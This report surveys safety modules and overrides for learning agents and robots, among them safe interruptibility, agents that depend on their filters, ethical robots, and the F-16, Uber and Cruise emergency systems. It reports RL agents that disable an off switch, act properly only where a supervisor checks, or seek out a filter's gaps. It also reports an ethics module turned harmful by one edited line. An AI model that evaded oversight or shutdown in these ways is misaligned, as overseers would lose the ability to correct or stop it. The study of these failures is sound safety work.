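Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa started with the intended behaviour, then learned policies that earned less. Q-learning assigns a value of 3 to exploiting in reality and 2 to completing, whatever the supervisor does. It therefore assigns choosing reality a value of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, although the agent actually loses points. Empirical Sarsa avoids reality because the supervisor would stop it there.

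The evolution strategy needed far more training, but it found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves properly where the supervisor checks and exploits the flaw elsewhere. This is circumvention through the policy incentive. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably the best outcomes despite their low reward, because the supervisor can see from the constant stops that something is wrong with the reward. That is a good argument if somebody investigates the stops, but otherwise the agent keeps failing.

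*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which Everitt co-wrote, questions part of this analysis. It redraws the diagram behind the two incentives because readers could take the original to mean that the agent sees the override before it decides. It also shows that reading incentives off such diagrams can give wrong answers when parts of the environment adapt to one another. The differences between the methods still hold, because the convergence proofs and the 100 runs don't depend on the diagrams.

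### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt also used two small grid worlds adapted from earlier research. In one, a supervisor may permanently stop the agent on its way to the goal, unless the agent first detours to a button that disables its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky is on the direct path to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but from then on a random action replaces the agent's choice 90% of the time, usually taking it away from the goal.

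| Method | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No method handled both the off switch and the whisky correctly. An agent that ignores overrides while learning leaves the off switch alone, but it also ignores the stumbling that follows drinking the whisky. A delivery robot that learned this way could keep taking a bumpy shortcut that damages its steering, because it would value each later position as if the steering still worked.

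A designer can fix this by choosing which action the algorithm records. If it records the proposed action after the agent drinks the whisky, Q-learning treats the stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the bottle. It can still record the executed action when a supervisor steps in. But the designer has to decide beforehand which disturbances to treat each way. This approach also fails when the override depends on how the policy would behave elsewhere, as with the supervisor that checks a simulation.

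The proofs that overrides don't affect what Q-learning eventually learns also assume that the agent keeps executing every action in every state, including the forbidden ones, so they don't cover a safety module that never fails. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let some interruptions fail, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. In one of their schedules this probability can be 1/log t at step t, which is still about 7% after a million steps. That may be acceptable for getting a robot out of the rain, but not for a shield that has to prevent every collision. If a shield always blocks an action, the action's Q-value stays at its arbitrary initial value, which can determine whether the agent keeps proposing it.

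### Training through a filter with gaps

When an agent trains through a safety filter, the algorithm usually records the proposed action rather than the executed one. It attributes the result to the proposed action and treats the filter as part of the environment, so even Q-learning accounts for overrides. The post-shielded delivery robot could learn to propose the aisle this way. By the separation theorem of Oh and colleagues, training this way does not reduce long-run performance if the filter is perfect.

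Training a task policy through an imperfect filter can reward the policy for finding the filter's gaps. In *FAITH*, a vehicle that moves along a line learned to leave its permitted zone for extra reward when its filter was inaccurate about the brakes. When the researchers instead trained a new task policy through their finished filter, 99.98% of runs were safe, although the reward was the same.

Recording executed actions gives an agent less reason to seek out a gap in the filter, but the gap remains. Suppose a forbidden action is worth 10 in each of 100 rooms, the permitted one is worth 5, and the filter blocks the forbidden action in 99 rooms. An agent that has learned these values and ignores the filter proposes the forbidden action everywhere. If it visits the rooms equally often, it carries out that action 1% of the time. An agent trained through the filter can learn to go to the unguarded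 room and carry out the forbidden action on every visit. The first agent does less harm, but the filter has to block it almost every time, and it gets little work done if the fallback is to wait.

### Taking the safety module away

A policy that ignores overrides while learning will still take the forbidden action once the safety module is removed if the reward doesn't account for the harm. Training through the module can instead make the policy rely on it. If a filter always brakes in time, a robot that drives at a wall at full speed loses no reward, so it may never learn to brake.

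In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to find out how often this happens. The agents balanced a pendulum or docked a simulated spacecraft, which had to arrive slowly enough not to crash. The safety module enforced a speed limit that decreased as the spacecraft approached. The table shows success rates for agents trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO) with one type of safety module, each tested with and without the module.

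| Task | Penalty for overrides | Success with module | Success without module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two-dimensional docking, many agents depended on the module, but others that differed only in random seed did not. One successful run without the module is therefore weak evidence that the training method prevents reliance. Penalizing agents for each overridden step reduced reliance in that task but didn't eliminate it. The penalty was only 0.001 per step, against a reward of 1 for docking, and Hamilton and colleagues did not test larger ones.

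The best results came from a safety module that checked a precomputed safe set and handed control to a fallback policy only at the last moment. Filters that made small corrections were less suitable for training, perhaps because they kept the agent from exploring as widely. Agents trained without a module and penalized for actual violations were consistently among the best when tested without one, but they had to commit violations to learn.

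### Overrides as a penalised ending

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, designed a method, SAILR, for policies that will later run without their safety module. The module compares the proposed action with what the fallback policy would do:

advantage = (risk after the proposed action) − (risk if the fallback acts now)

The module compares the risk of the proposed action with the risk of the fallback's action, assuming in both cases that the fallback policy takes over afterwards. It overrides the proposal when the proposal's risk exceeds the fallback's by more than a tolerance η. With η = 0.05 and a fallback risk of 0.10, it allows an action with a risk of 0.12 and blocks one with a risk of 0.30. If failure is almost certain either way, with a risk of 0.95 for the proposal and 0.94 for the fallback, it lets the task policy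 continue. A module that blocked every action above a fixed risk would hand control to the fallback in that case, even though the fallback could barely reduce the risk.

After an override, the fallback policy guides the real robot to safety. In the training data, however, the run ends at the override with a reward of −1. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an agent always does better by continuing. The best policy for this modified problem never triggers an override, as long as the module allows at least one action in every situation.

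Wagener and colleagues prove a limit on the chance of failure once the module is gone. If the module's risk estimates are accurate, this chance, with later failures counting for less, is at most

fallback's risk at the start + η / (1 − γ) + ε

where ε is how far the learned policy's return falls short of the best in the modified problem. The result is less reassuring in numbers. With γ = 0.99, returns can reach 100, so a policy within 1% of that maximum can have an ε of 1, and a limit of 1 on a probability rules nothing out. A tolerance of 0.05 adds another 5. The proof explains why the design should work, but a builder still has to test the policy without the module.

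In one experiment by Wagener and colleagues, a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah earned reward for speed but had to keep part of its body within a range of heights. With a simple module that predicted the height after the next action, the robot committed no violations during training, but it was consistently unsafe once the researchers removed the module. Versions of the module that planned several steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe. The researchers think the simple module probably left the agent with no permitted action in some situations, so it could not learn to avoid overrides there. The clean training record therefore showed only that the policy was safe with the module in place.

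SAILR reduces the agent's reliance on overrides by penalizing it when they occur. This teaches the agent to avoid overrides, which safe interruptibility is meant to prevent. The penalty is useful when the agent can avoid an override only by acting safely. If the agent could also avoid one by disabling a switch or moving out of a sensor's view, the penalty would encourage that too.

### Do the results hold for deep networks?

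Langlois and Everitt's proofs cover agents that store a separate Q-value for every state and action. Deep networks instead estimate values for states they were not trained on, and many are trained by adjusting a policy directly. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

In a small test by Langlois and Everitt, learning methods responded differently to being overridden. An agent chose among three options worth 1, 0 and −1, and a supervisor tended to execute whichever options the policy made least likely. The evolution strategy adapted by giving most of its probability to the worst option, and averaged 0.55. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always chose the best option and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE, an early method that makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them, divided its choices almost evenly between the two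 better options and averaged −0.54. Unlike Q-learning, it responded to the overrides, but it did not adapt to them successfully. PPO belongs to the same family of methods as REINFORCE, so the results for Q-learning are a poor guide to how PPO will behave.

Hamilton and colleagues trained PPO agents on data that recorded the executed actions. In two-dimensional docking, these agents still did worse without the module, so recording executed actions was not enough to prevent reliance. Across their experiments, reliance was more common with PPO than with soft actor-critic (SAC), which can learn from data collected by earlier policies. However, the designers had chosen the docking rewards with PPO in mind, and SAC struggled to learn docking.

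SAC did much worse in a recent test with simulated teams of robots. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) wanted to remove the filter because it needs every robot's position and proposed command, and each calculation for 20 robots takes 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time available between commands. They trained teams of three with the filter on and tested them without it, both in the original task and in teams of 16.

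| Training method | Collisions, 3 robots | Goals reached, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots | Goals reached, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Learning from executed actions | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Executed actions and imitation of the filter | 0.0% | 93.4% | 7.0% | 99.6% |
| Imitation of the filter alone | 0.0% | 93.2% | 2.0% | 92.6% |

The collision figures give the share of episodes with at least one collision. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute SAC's result to action aliasing, which led SAC to overvalue dangerous proposals that the filter had corrected. Learning only from executed actions removed most collisions in the original task, which fits Langlois and Everitt's account of why the recorded action matters.

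The remaining 8% and the failure with 16 robots have another cause. The filter had kept the robots out of near-collisions, so the training data contained almost none. In practice, then, the assumption that an agent tries every action in every state did not hold. Gadipudi and colleagues filled the gap without putting any robot in a dangerous situation during training. They made up near-collisions, computed what the filter would do in each one, and trained the policy to do the same.

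The resulting policy had no collisions in 300 episodes of the original task, but it reached fewer goals because the robots sometimes waited at narrow gaps. In 17 of 18 flights with three or five small drones, every drone reached its goal without contact. With 16 robots, there were collisions in 7% of episodes, so copying the filter did not give the policy the filter's guarantee. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the filter on after training, which is safer whenever the robot can run it fast enough.

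These deep-learning tests measure how much agents rely on their safety modules. The docking spacecraft and the robot teams could not disable those modules or hide from them, so the results don't show whether deep agents would learn to do so as readily as empirical Sarsa did in the off-switch test.

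## Robots with a separate ethics module

Most of the safety modules described so far keep an agent from causing harm itself. But sometimes a robot can prevent harm only by leaving its task to intervene. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, and his colleagues built an ethics module for such cases. It predicts how each action will affect people as well as the robot.

### The consequence engine

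*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) calls the module a consequence engine. It simulates each action the robot could take next, predicts where the robot and any people nearby will end up, and scores the danger to each. In the paper's example, a robot and a person are heading for a hole. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

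| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Move ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Move straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Move ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If every action is equally safe for the person, the engine lets through the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it lets through only the actions with the lowest danger score for the person. In this example, only moving right remains, so the robot bumps into the person to keep her out of the hole.

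The ordinary controller then chooses among the remaining actions. According to an article on the robotics site Robohub, the engine only rules out bad actions and doesn't choose what the robot does. But when only one action is left, as in this example, ruling out the others determines what the robot does.

The real robots used a weighted score instead of this ranking. The score favoured actions that brought the robot closer to its goal. When the engine predicted danger for somebody else, it added a stronger preference for moving towards them.

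Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on small wheeled robots. Robot A had the engine. Robot H stood in for a person and drove straight at a virtual hole it couldn't detect. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 actions, each ten seconds ahead. In every run, A left its route and cut H off. H swerved to avoid A and so missed the hole, and A went on to its goal.

This shows that a simple robot can predict and prevent an accident in real time, but the conditions were favourable. A laptop ran the simulation, an overhead tracking system located the robots, and the researchers had programmed the hole into the engine's model. A real person might not swerve as reliably as H did.

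### Two people in danger

The researchers then added a second stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole. In 33 runs reported in a blog post by Winfield (2014), A saved both robots 3 times, one 16 times and neither 14 times, although it clearly had time to save one. The videos showed A starting towards one robot, turning towards the other and losing too much time.

A dithered because it made a new decision every half second and kept no record of the last one. The two dangers were almost equal, so a small change in position could reverse the choice. A could travel 10 centimetres a second, and the other robots about 7. If H and H2 were in opposite directions and A changed its target at every decision, after five seconds A would be back where it started and each of the others would be 35 centimetres closer to the hole. The scoring may have made this worse, because it summed the preferences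 for moving towards each robot in danger, and the total could favour a point between them, much as averaging two steering commands can.

When A did save a robot, it was because small differences in starting time and position let the engine detect one danger before the other. A rule that made A pick one robot and stick with it until that robot was safe or out of reach could have had the same effect. Winfield and colleagues left out any rule for choosing because they thought ethicists should decide whom to save. That is a good reason not to let engineers rank people, but choosing at random doesn't require ranking them. A reader of the blog post quoted this remedy from Isaac Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, in which a robot facing two equal harms chooses at random and sticks to its choice.

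A later version of the module discourages needless switching. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) let the module impose an action only if that action scores at least 0.2 more than the next best. They tested this with one robot in danger. With two in equal danger, the margin could prevent either rescue, because neither would score 0.2 more than the other and the robot would continue towards its ordinary goal. To avoid switching back and forth, the robot has to first choose which one to rescue, then apply the margin only when it considers changing its target.

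### Does the person always come first?

The 2017 module ran on a humanoid robot and followed Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put people's safety first, obedience second and the robot's own safety last. It rated the safety of the person and the robot with the formula

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the predicted final distance from the danger in metres. The value is 0.08 at the danger itself, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at 50.

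The robot behaved as intended in four experiments. It avoided a dangerous place when it had no orders, went there when ordered to, and blocked a second robot that was walking into danger. When it had orders to go elsewhere, it blocked the other robot first and then obeyed.

However, the module combines these concerns into one score, which doesn't always give priority to the person's safety. If the person's predicted safety is 0.75 or less, that value is the action's score. Otherwise, the score depends on the robot's own safety and on whether it obeys its orders. An action that leaves the person 33 centimetres from the danger therefore scores about 0.69. If nobody has given an order, an action that keeps the person safe but takes the robot right into the danger scores no more than 0.08, so the robot would choose the first action even though it leaves the person less safe.

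Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, had already built a version of the engine that strictly ranks people above the robot. They used a program that examines every possible run of a system to prove that the engine selects an action predicted to let a person fall only if every other action would do the same. They acknowledge that the ranking is inflexible. For example, the robot can't move slightly too close to a person to save itself from destruction.

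They also put the engine in a simulated robot on a five-by-five grid, with a hole in the middle and two people who might walk towards it. One person never fell in, but the other fell with a probability of about 72%, even though the engine followed its ranking perfectly. The robot made its first move before it could detect that anyone was in danger. Its ordinary controller picked the safe square closest to the goal, which put the hole between the robot and the second person. The engine simulated only one action at a time, so it didn't rule out a move that would make a later rescue impossible. The supervisor in Pac-Man let the player walk into traps for the same reason.

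### One changed line of code

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, tested how easily someone could turn an ethics module against the people it was meant to help. One humanoid robot stood in for a person who had to step on one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. A second robot had the correct answer and an ethics module. About once a second, the module predicted the results of five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either button.

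The module scored each result with the same safety formula, but the distance in the formula was now measured from the wrong button. Vanderelst and Winfield changed one line of code, which determined whose score counted.

| Robot | Score it maximises | Person heads for the correct button | Person heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | The person's | Does nothing | Points to the correct button |
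| Competitive | Its own | Takes the correct button and blocks the person | Takes the correct button |
| Aggressive | The person's, with a minus sign | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising", because a robot must predict what people will do whether it is helping or harming them. They worry that a manufacturer could hide subtle unethical behaviour in a robot for profit, or that a user could choose harmful settings. They consider hacking the most serious risk, since an attacker could alter the ethics settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars. In the 2016 version of the paper, they still recommended ethical robots, provided that laws prevented misuse. In the 2018 version, they express "serious doubts" about building ethical decisions into robots whose failures could endanger people.

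The experiment shows convincingly what happens once somebody can edit the code, but it is weaker evidence for leaving the module out. A driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will go to avoid them, and an attacker could misuse those predictions whether or not the car has an ethics module. Vanderelst and Winfield reply that an explicit module makes the attack much easier, because a few rules control the behaviour.

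Rules kept in one place are also easier to check, which the 2017 paper gives as a reason for a separate layer. An inspector could spot a stray minus sign in a short scoring rule, and a test with two buttons would reveal it too. But an inspection covers only the version the inspector saw, so the manufacturer also has to prevent later changes.

Hard-coding the rules would keep users from adjusting them but would also make mistakes harder to correct. Encryption would help against hackers unless they stole the keys. Vanderelst and Winfield also suggest that a robot could check its rules with a secure server. In the 2016 version, a failed check disables the robot, while in the 2018 version it disables only the ethics module. Disabling the whole robot is better if the robot is unsafe without the module, but not if a sudden stop would endanger people.

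Another protection is to let the ethics module block actions but not start them. The aggressive robot could point to the wrong button because its module could do both. If the module had only been able to block actions, the robot would have stood still, because its ordinary controller had given it no goal.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a module that sits between an armed robot's controller and its weapons. The module checks each proposed attack, and its main power is to veto attacks. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012) call the module an ethical governor, after the device that kept steam engines within safe limits.

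The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". It then allows an attack only if the answer to all four of these questions is yes:

1. Has the robot identified the target with enough certainty? If not, it can move to get a better view.
2. Does the attack respect every prohibition in the laws of war and the mission's rules? A single violation blocks it.
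3. Do the mission's rules require an attack? Permission alone is not enough.
4. Is the expected harm to civilians proportionate to the target's military importance? The governor searches for the weapon, firing pattern and position that would do the least collateral damage, and blocks the attack if even the best option does too much.

After a veto, the governor reports which rule the attack would have broken, so that the robot or its commander can make a new plan. No military gain can outweigh a prohibition, but the last step weighs civilian harm against military importance.

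Arkin and colleagues tested the governor in simulation, with a drone whose controller proposed attacking every enemy it identified. In one mission, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a protected cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a bomb release position that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The rules allowed this because the convoy was militarily important. The simulations show that the governor can apply its rules, but the researchers made up the weapon data and the limits on civilian harm.

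It is unclear whether the US military ever intended to use the design. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers usually get little or no feedback after handing in such a project. In a Robohub interview, he said his group had developed an "intervening" version of the governor for health care.

### When both parts make the same mistake

The governor is separate from the controller, but it relies on the same perception. If the robot mistakes a group of civilians for enemy soldiers, the controller proposes an attack and the governor evaluates it as an attack on soldiers. Similarly, the rule that protects cemeteries works only if the robot or its mission data identifies the place as a cemetery.

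Suppose the vision system makes this mistake with one in every 100 groups of civilians. A governor that relies on the same system will accept all of these false identifications, although another rule may still block the attack. If a second system makes the same mistake equally often but its errors are unrelated to the first system's, both will misidentify only about one group in 10,000. Two cameras filming through the same smoke would do less well, because their errors would often coincide.

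Arkin and colleagues assume that targets are identified accurately, which they acknowledge is beyond the state of the art in most situations. They expect robots to surpass soldiers eventually because robots can use more sensors, process data faster and combine information from many viewpoints. That may happen, but the governor does not contribute to it. Dependence on sensors is still part of the debate about such weapons. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) describes autonomous weapons as choosing and attacking targets based on sensor processing rather than human input, and argues that they contravene human rights obligations.

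Winfield's experiments don't test this weakness, because the overhead tracking system supplied accurate positions and the researchers told the robots where the hole was or which button was correct. If the engine's model had left out the hole, the engine would have rated the path across it as safe for both the robot and the person.

Information from outside the robot can expose such errors. Arkin's group added another module that compares the damage after an attack with what the robot predicted. If the damage is much worse than predicted, the module raises a number the researchers call guilt. As guilt rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive, until it can only do work such as reconnaissance. In one simulated mission, the robot predicted no civilian casualties from a bomb, and troops on the ground corrected that estimate only after the attack, when they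 reported two deaths. Guilt also rises more slowly on important missions, so the robot can keep its weapons longer after the same mistake.

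## Emergency systems in a fighter jet and in self-driving cars

Arkin's group tested its governor in simulation, and the hole in Winfield's experiments was virtual. This section compares three safety modules that operated where mistakes can kill people, and whose behaviour is described in official reports: the F-16 fighter's ground collision system, the emergency braking of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, and the pull-over manoeuvre of a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023.

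### How the F-16 pulls itself up

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to such crashes. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) software takes control from the pilot just before a crash of this kind would happen. In this report's terms, the pilot is the task policy and an automatic climb is the fallback policy.

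*Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) describes a computer that continually predicts the path the jet would follow if it began to recover at that moment. In the predicted recovery, the autopilot waits briefly, rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and climbs away. The prediction accounts for the jet's mass, configuration and available thrust.

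The computer then compares this path with a stored digital map of ground heights. It scans the area ahead, sorts the map points into distance bands and keeps only the highest point in each, which gives a side profile of the terrain. A peak slightly to one side therefore counts as if it were straight ahead. Both the path and the terrain profile include an allowance for error. The autopilot takes over at the last moment when the predicted recovery would still clear the ground.

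A simplified example shows why this moment can't be a fixed altitude. Suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees towards flat ground at 200 metres per second, so it loses 100 metres of height every second. Gravity cancels about 1 g of the 5 g pull, so the jet's path curves upwards with a radius of about

200² / (4 × 9.8) ≈ 1,020 metres

Levelling out from a 30-degree dive takes 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 137 metres of height. If the delay and the roll take one second, the jet loses another 100 metres, so the recovery has to start at about 237 metres plus the error allowance. If the jet is upside down and needs two more seconds to roll upright, the recovery has to start at about 437 metres plus the allowance.

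Skoog describes an autopilot that "momentarily takes control from pilot". The pilot resumes flying once the jet has climbed clear. A disoriented pilot can also start a recovery with a switch.

The computer checks whether a recovery would still succeed, much as the simulated car's filter checked whether its fallback policy could still stop the car safely. To test this with people on board, Skoog planned to aim a jet at a mountain and measure the margin, meaning the number of seconds left in which a recovery could start and still succeed. The first runs would leave at least four seconds, and later ones three, two and finally 1.5, so the crew would have some time to pull up themselves if the system did nothing.

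### Why avoiding collisions comes third

Skoog lists the system's design requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system may act only if it is reasonably certain not to make the situation worse.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

This is a lexicographic order in which the module's main purpose ranks last. The FAA VAIL project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that research has shown pilots switch off any automatic system that keeps interfering with normal flying, which leaves them without its protection. Needless climbs can also distract or disorient a pilot, which is itself dangerous. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the development team concluded early on that the system had to be "nuisance free".

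A hypothetical example shows how the ranking can save lives. Suppose a cautious version of the system prevents every crash while it is on, but annoyed pilots switch it off on one flight in five. If crashes are otherwise equally likely on all flights, it prevents 80% of them. If a version that waits longer misses 2% of crashes but pilots always leave it on, it prevents 98%.

The ranking works for the F-16 because waiting until the last moment adds little risk. The ground doesn't move, engineers can predict the climb accurately, and climbing is almost always the right response. If any of these were uncertain, waiting that long would cause more failures.

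The system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, according to an undated count by the Air Force Research Laboratory. Space Daily's *NASA-Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot In Fourth Confirmed Rescue* reports that one of the pilots had lost consciousness. The F-35 began receiving the system in 2019, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites an official estimate that it will prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the F-35 fleet's service life.

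The laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this type, which account for 75% of fatalities. At that rate, about a quarter of fatalities would remain, mostly from other causes. But the laboratory doesn't report how many jets hit the ground with the system on board, so its count of rescues isn't enough to confirm the 98% estimate.

Some crashes result from the system's design. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* includes cases where a pilot has flown into a position, such as a box canyon, from which no manoeuvre can avoid the ground. Because the system must not impede the pilot, it can't always intervene early enough to prevent this. It also relies on a stored map, so it would presumably not react to a new mast missing from the map. And if its integrity checks find faulty data, it must stay passive under the first requirement,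 which leaves the pilot without protection.

Other losses happened while the system was still in development. Engineers had worked on it for 22 years with an experimental F-16, and in 1995 the system saved that aircraft from a crash. By 2009, Skoog had counted seven crashes and five deaths since his project began that the system could have prevented.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system was travelling at about 44 mph on a lit road in Tempe, Arizona. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and she died.

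In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
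| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Along that lane and standing still in turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman in good time and tracked her until the crash. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it had no record of her steady sideways movement. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to build up a history, it predicted that she would follow her lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross the road outside a crosswalk, but only after tracking an object it consistently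 classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

The lost time mattered because the car could still have stopped when it was 2.6 seconds from impact. It was about 50 metres away, and stopping required a steady deceleration of about 4 metres per second squared, while Uber's system allowed up to 7. At 1.5 seconds before impact the system planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later that plan no longer worked.

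### A one-second pause

Uber limited the system's deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which deceleration could build up to 5 metres per second cubed. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the system treated the situation as an emergency and suppressed braking for one second. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, while the human operator was supposed to take over. The system did not alert the operator when the pause began.

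If the danger remained after the pause, the system braked hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. In Tempe, the pause began 1.2 seconds before impact, and the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

Uber told investigators that it added the pause because false alarms could have made the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The concern was legitimate, since a car that brakes hard on an open road can cause a crash behind it. Cruise later had to recall software that could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from the rear (*Software may cause unexpected braking*, 2024). The NTSB accepted that a brief pause may be technically reasonable, but concluded that not braking when a crash could be softened but not avoided had increased the risk.

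Auto GCAS also waits to avoid needless interventions, but it calculates how long it can safely wait and then uses the full manoeuvre. Uber's system paused for one second regardless of how much time was left, and in this case the pause began when the system already needed more braking than it was allowed to use.

Removing the pause would not have been enough. If the car had begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact, with braking force increasing as fast as Uber's limit allowed, a rough calculation puts the impact speed in the low to mid 30s instead of 39 mph. After the crash, Uber raised that limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph, ignoring any delay in the brakes. Most of the harm came from recognising the danger so late, and the limits on braking then left the car able to do little about it.

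### The factory brakes

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists but switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* summarises Uber's early explanation that emergency braking was unavailable under computer control to reduce erratic behaviour. According to the NTSB's final report, Uber's own braking included the pause because of false alarms, while the Volvo system was off for compatibility reasons.

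Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system could misread the other's signals. Volvo also hadn't designed the brake module to choose between braking commands from two sources. The car had a task policy and a separate safety module but no arbitration between them, so the engineers switched the safety module off. A higher layer in a subsumption robot can suppress a lower one in a similar way.

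Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system braked 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her in 17 variations, partly because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the real car was travelling at about 43 mph, the top speed at which the system was meant to protect pedestrians. But when Thatcham Research, a British research centre, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the same model of car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

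When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it left the Volvo system on. Uber had moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority when both command emergency braking. It had also removed the pause, allowed hard braking to soften a crash, and stopped discarding an object's history when its classification changed. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this doesn't show that the pause was unnecessary at 45 mph.

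### The operator as the last safeguard

The car's factory automatic braking was off and Uber's own system was restricted in when it could brake, so Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond in time. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

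The NTSB's list of contributing factors starts with Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its operators. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras that could have shown operators using their phones, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. The NTSB also blamed insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, which it thought was possibly due to drugs.

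The operator had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. The NTSB cites research showing that people monitor automation badly, and do it worse as failures become rarer. A human is therefore a weak fallback policy for an emergency that develops in seconds, especially when the system warns them too late to respond. The finding about the operator explains why nobody braked that evening, but the findings about Uber are more useful to a designer because another operator could easily have looked away too.

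### The robotaxi that moved again

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran robotaxis in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together this sequence from reports that Cruise had commissioned:

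| Seconds from the car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The car's system commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | The system detects abnormal wheel movement and starts to stop the car |
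| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

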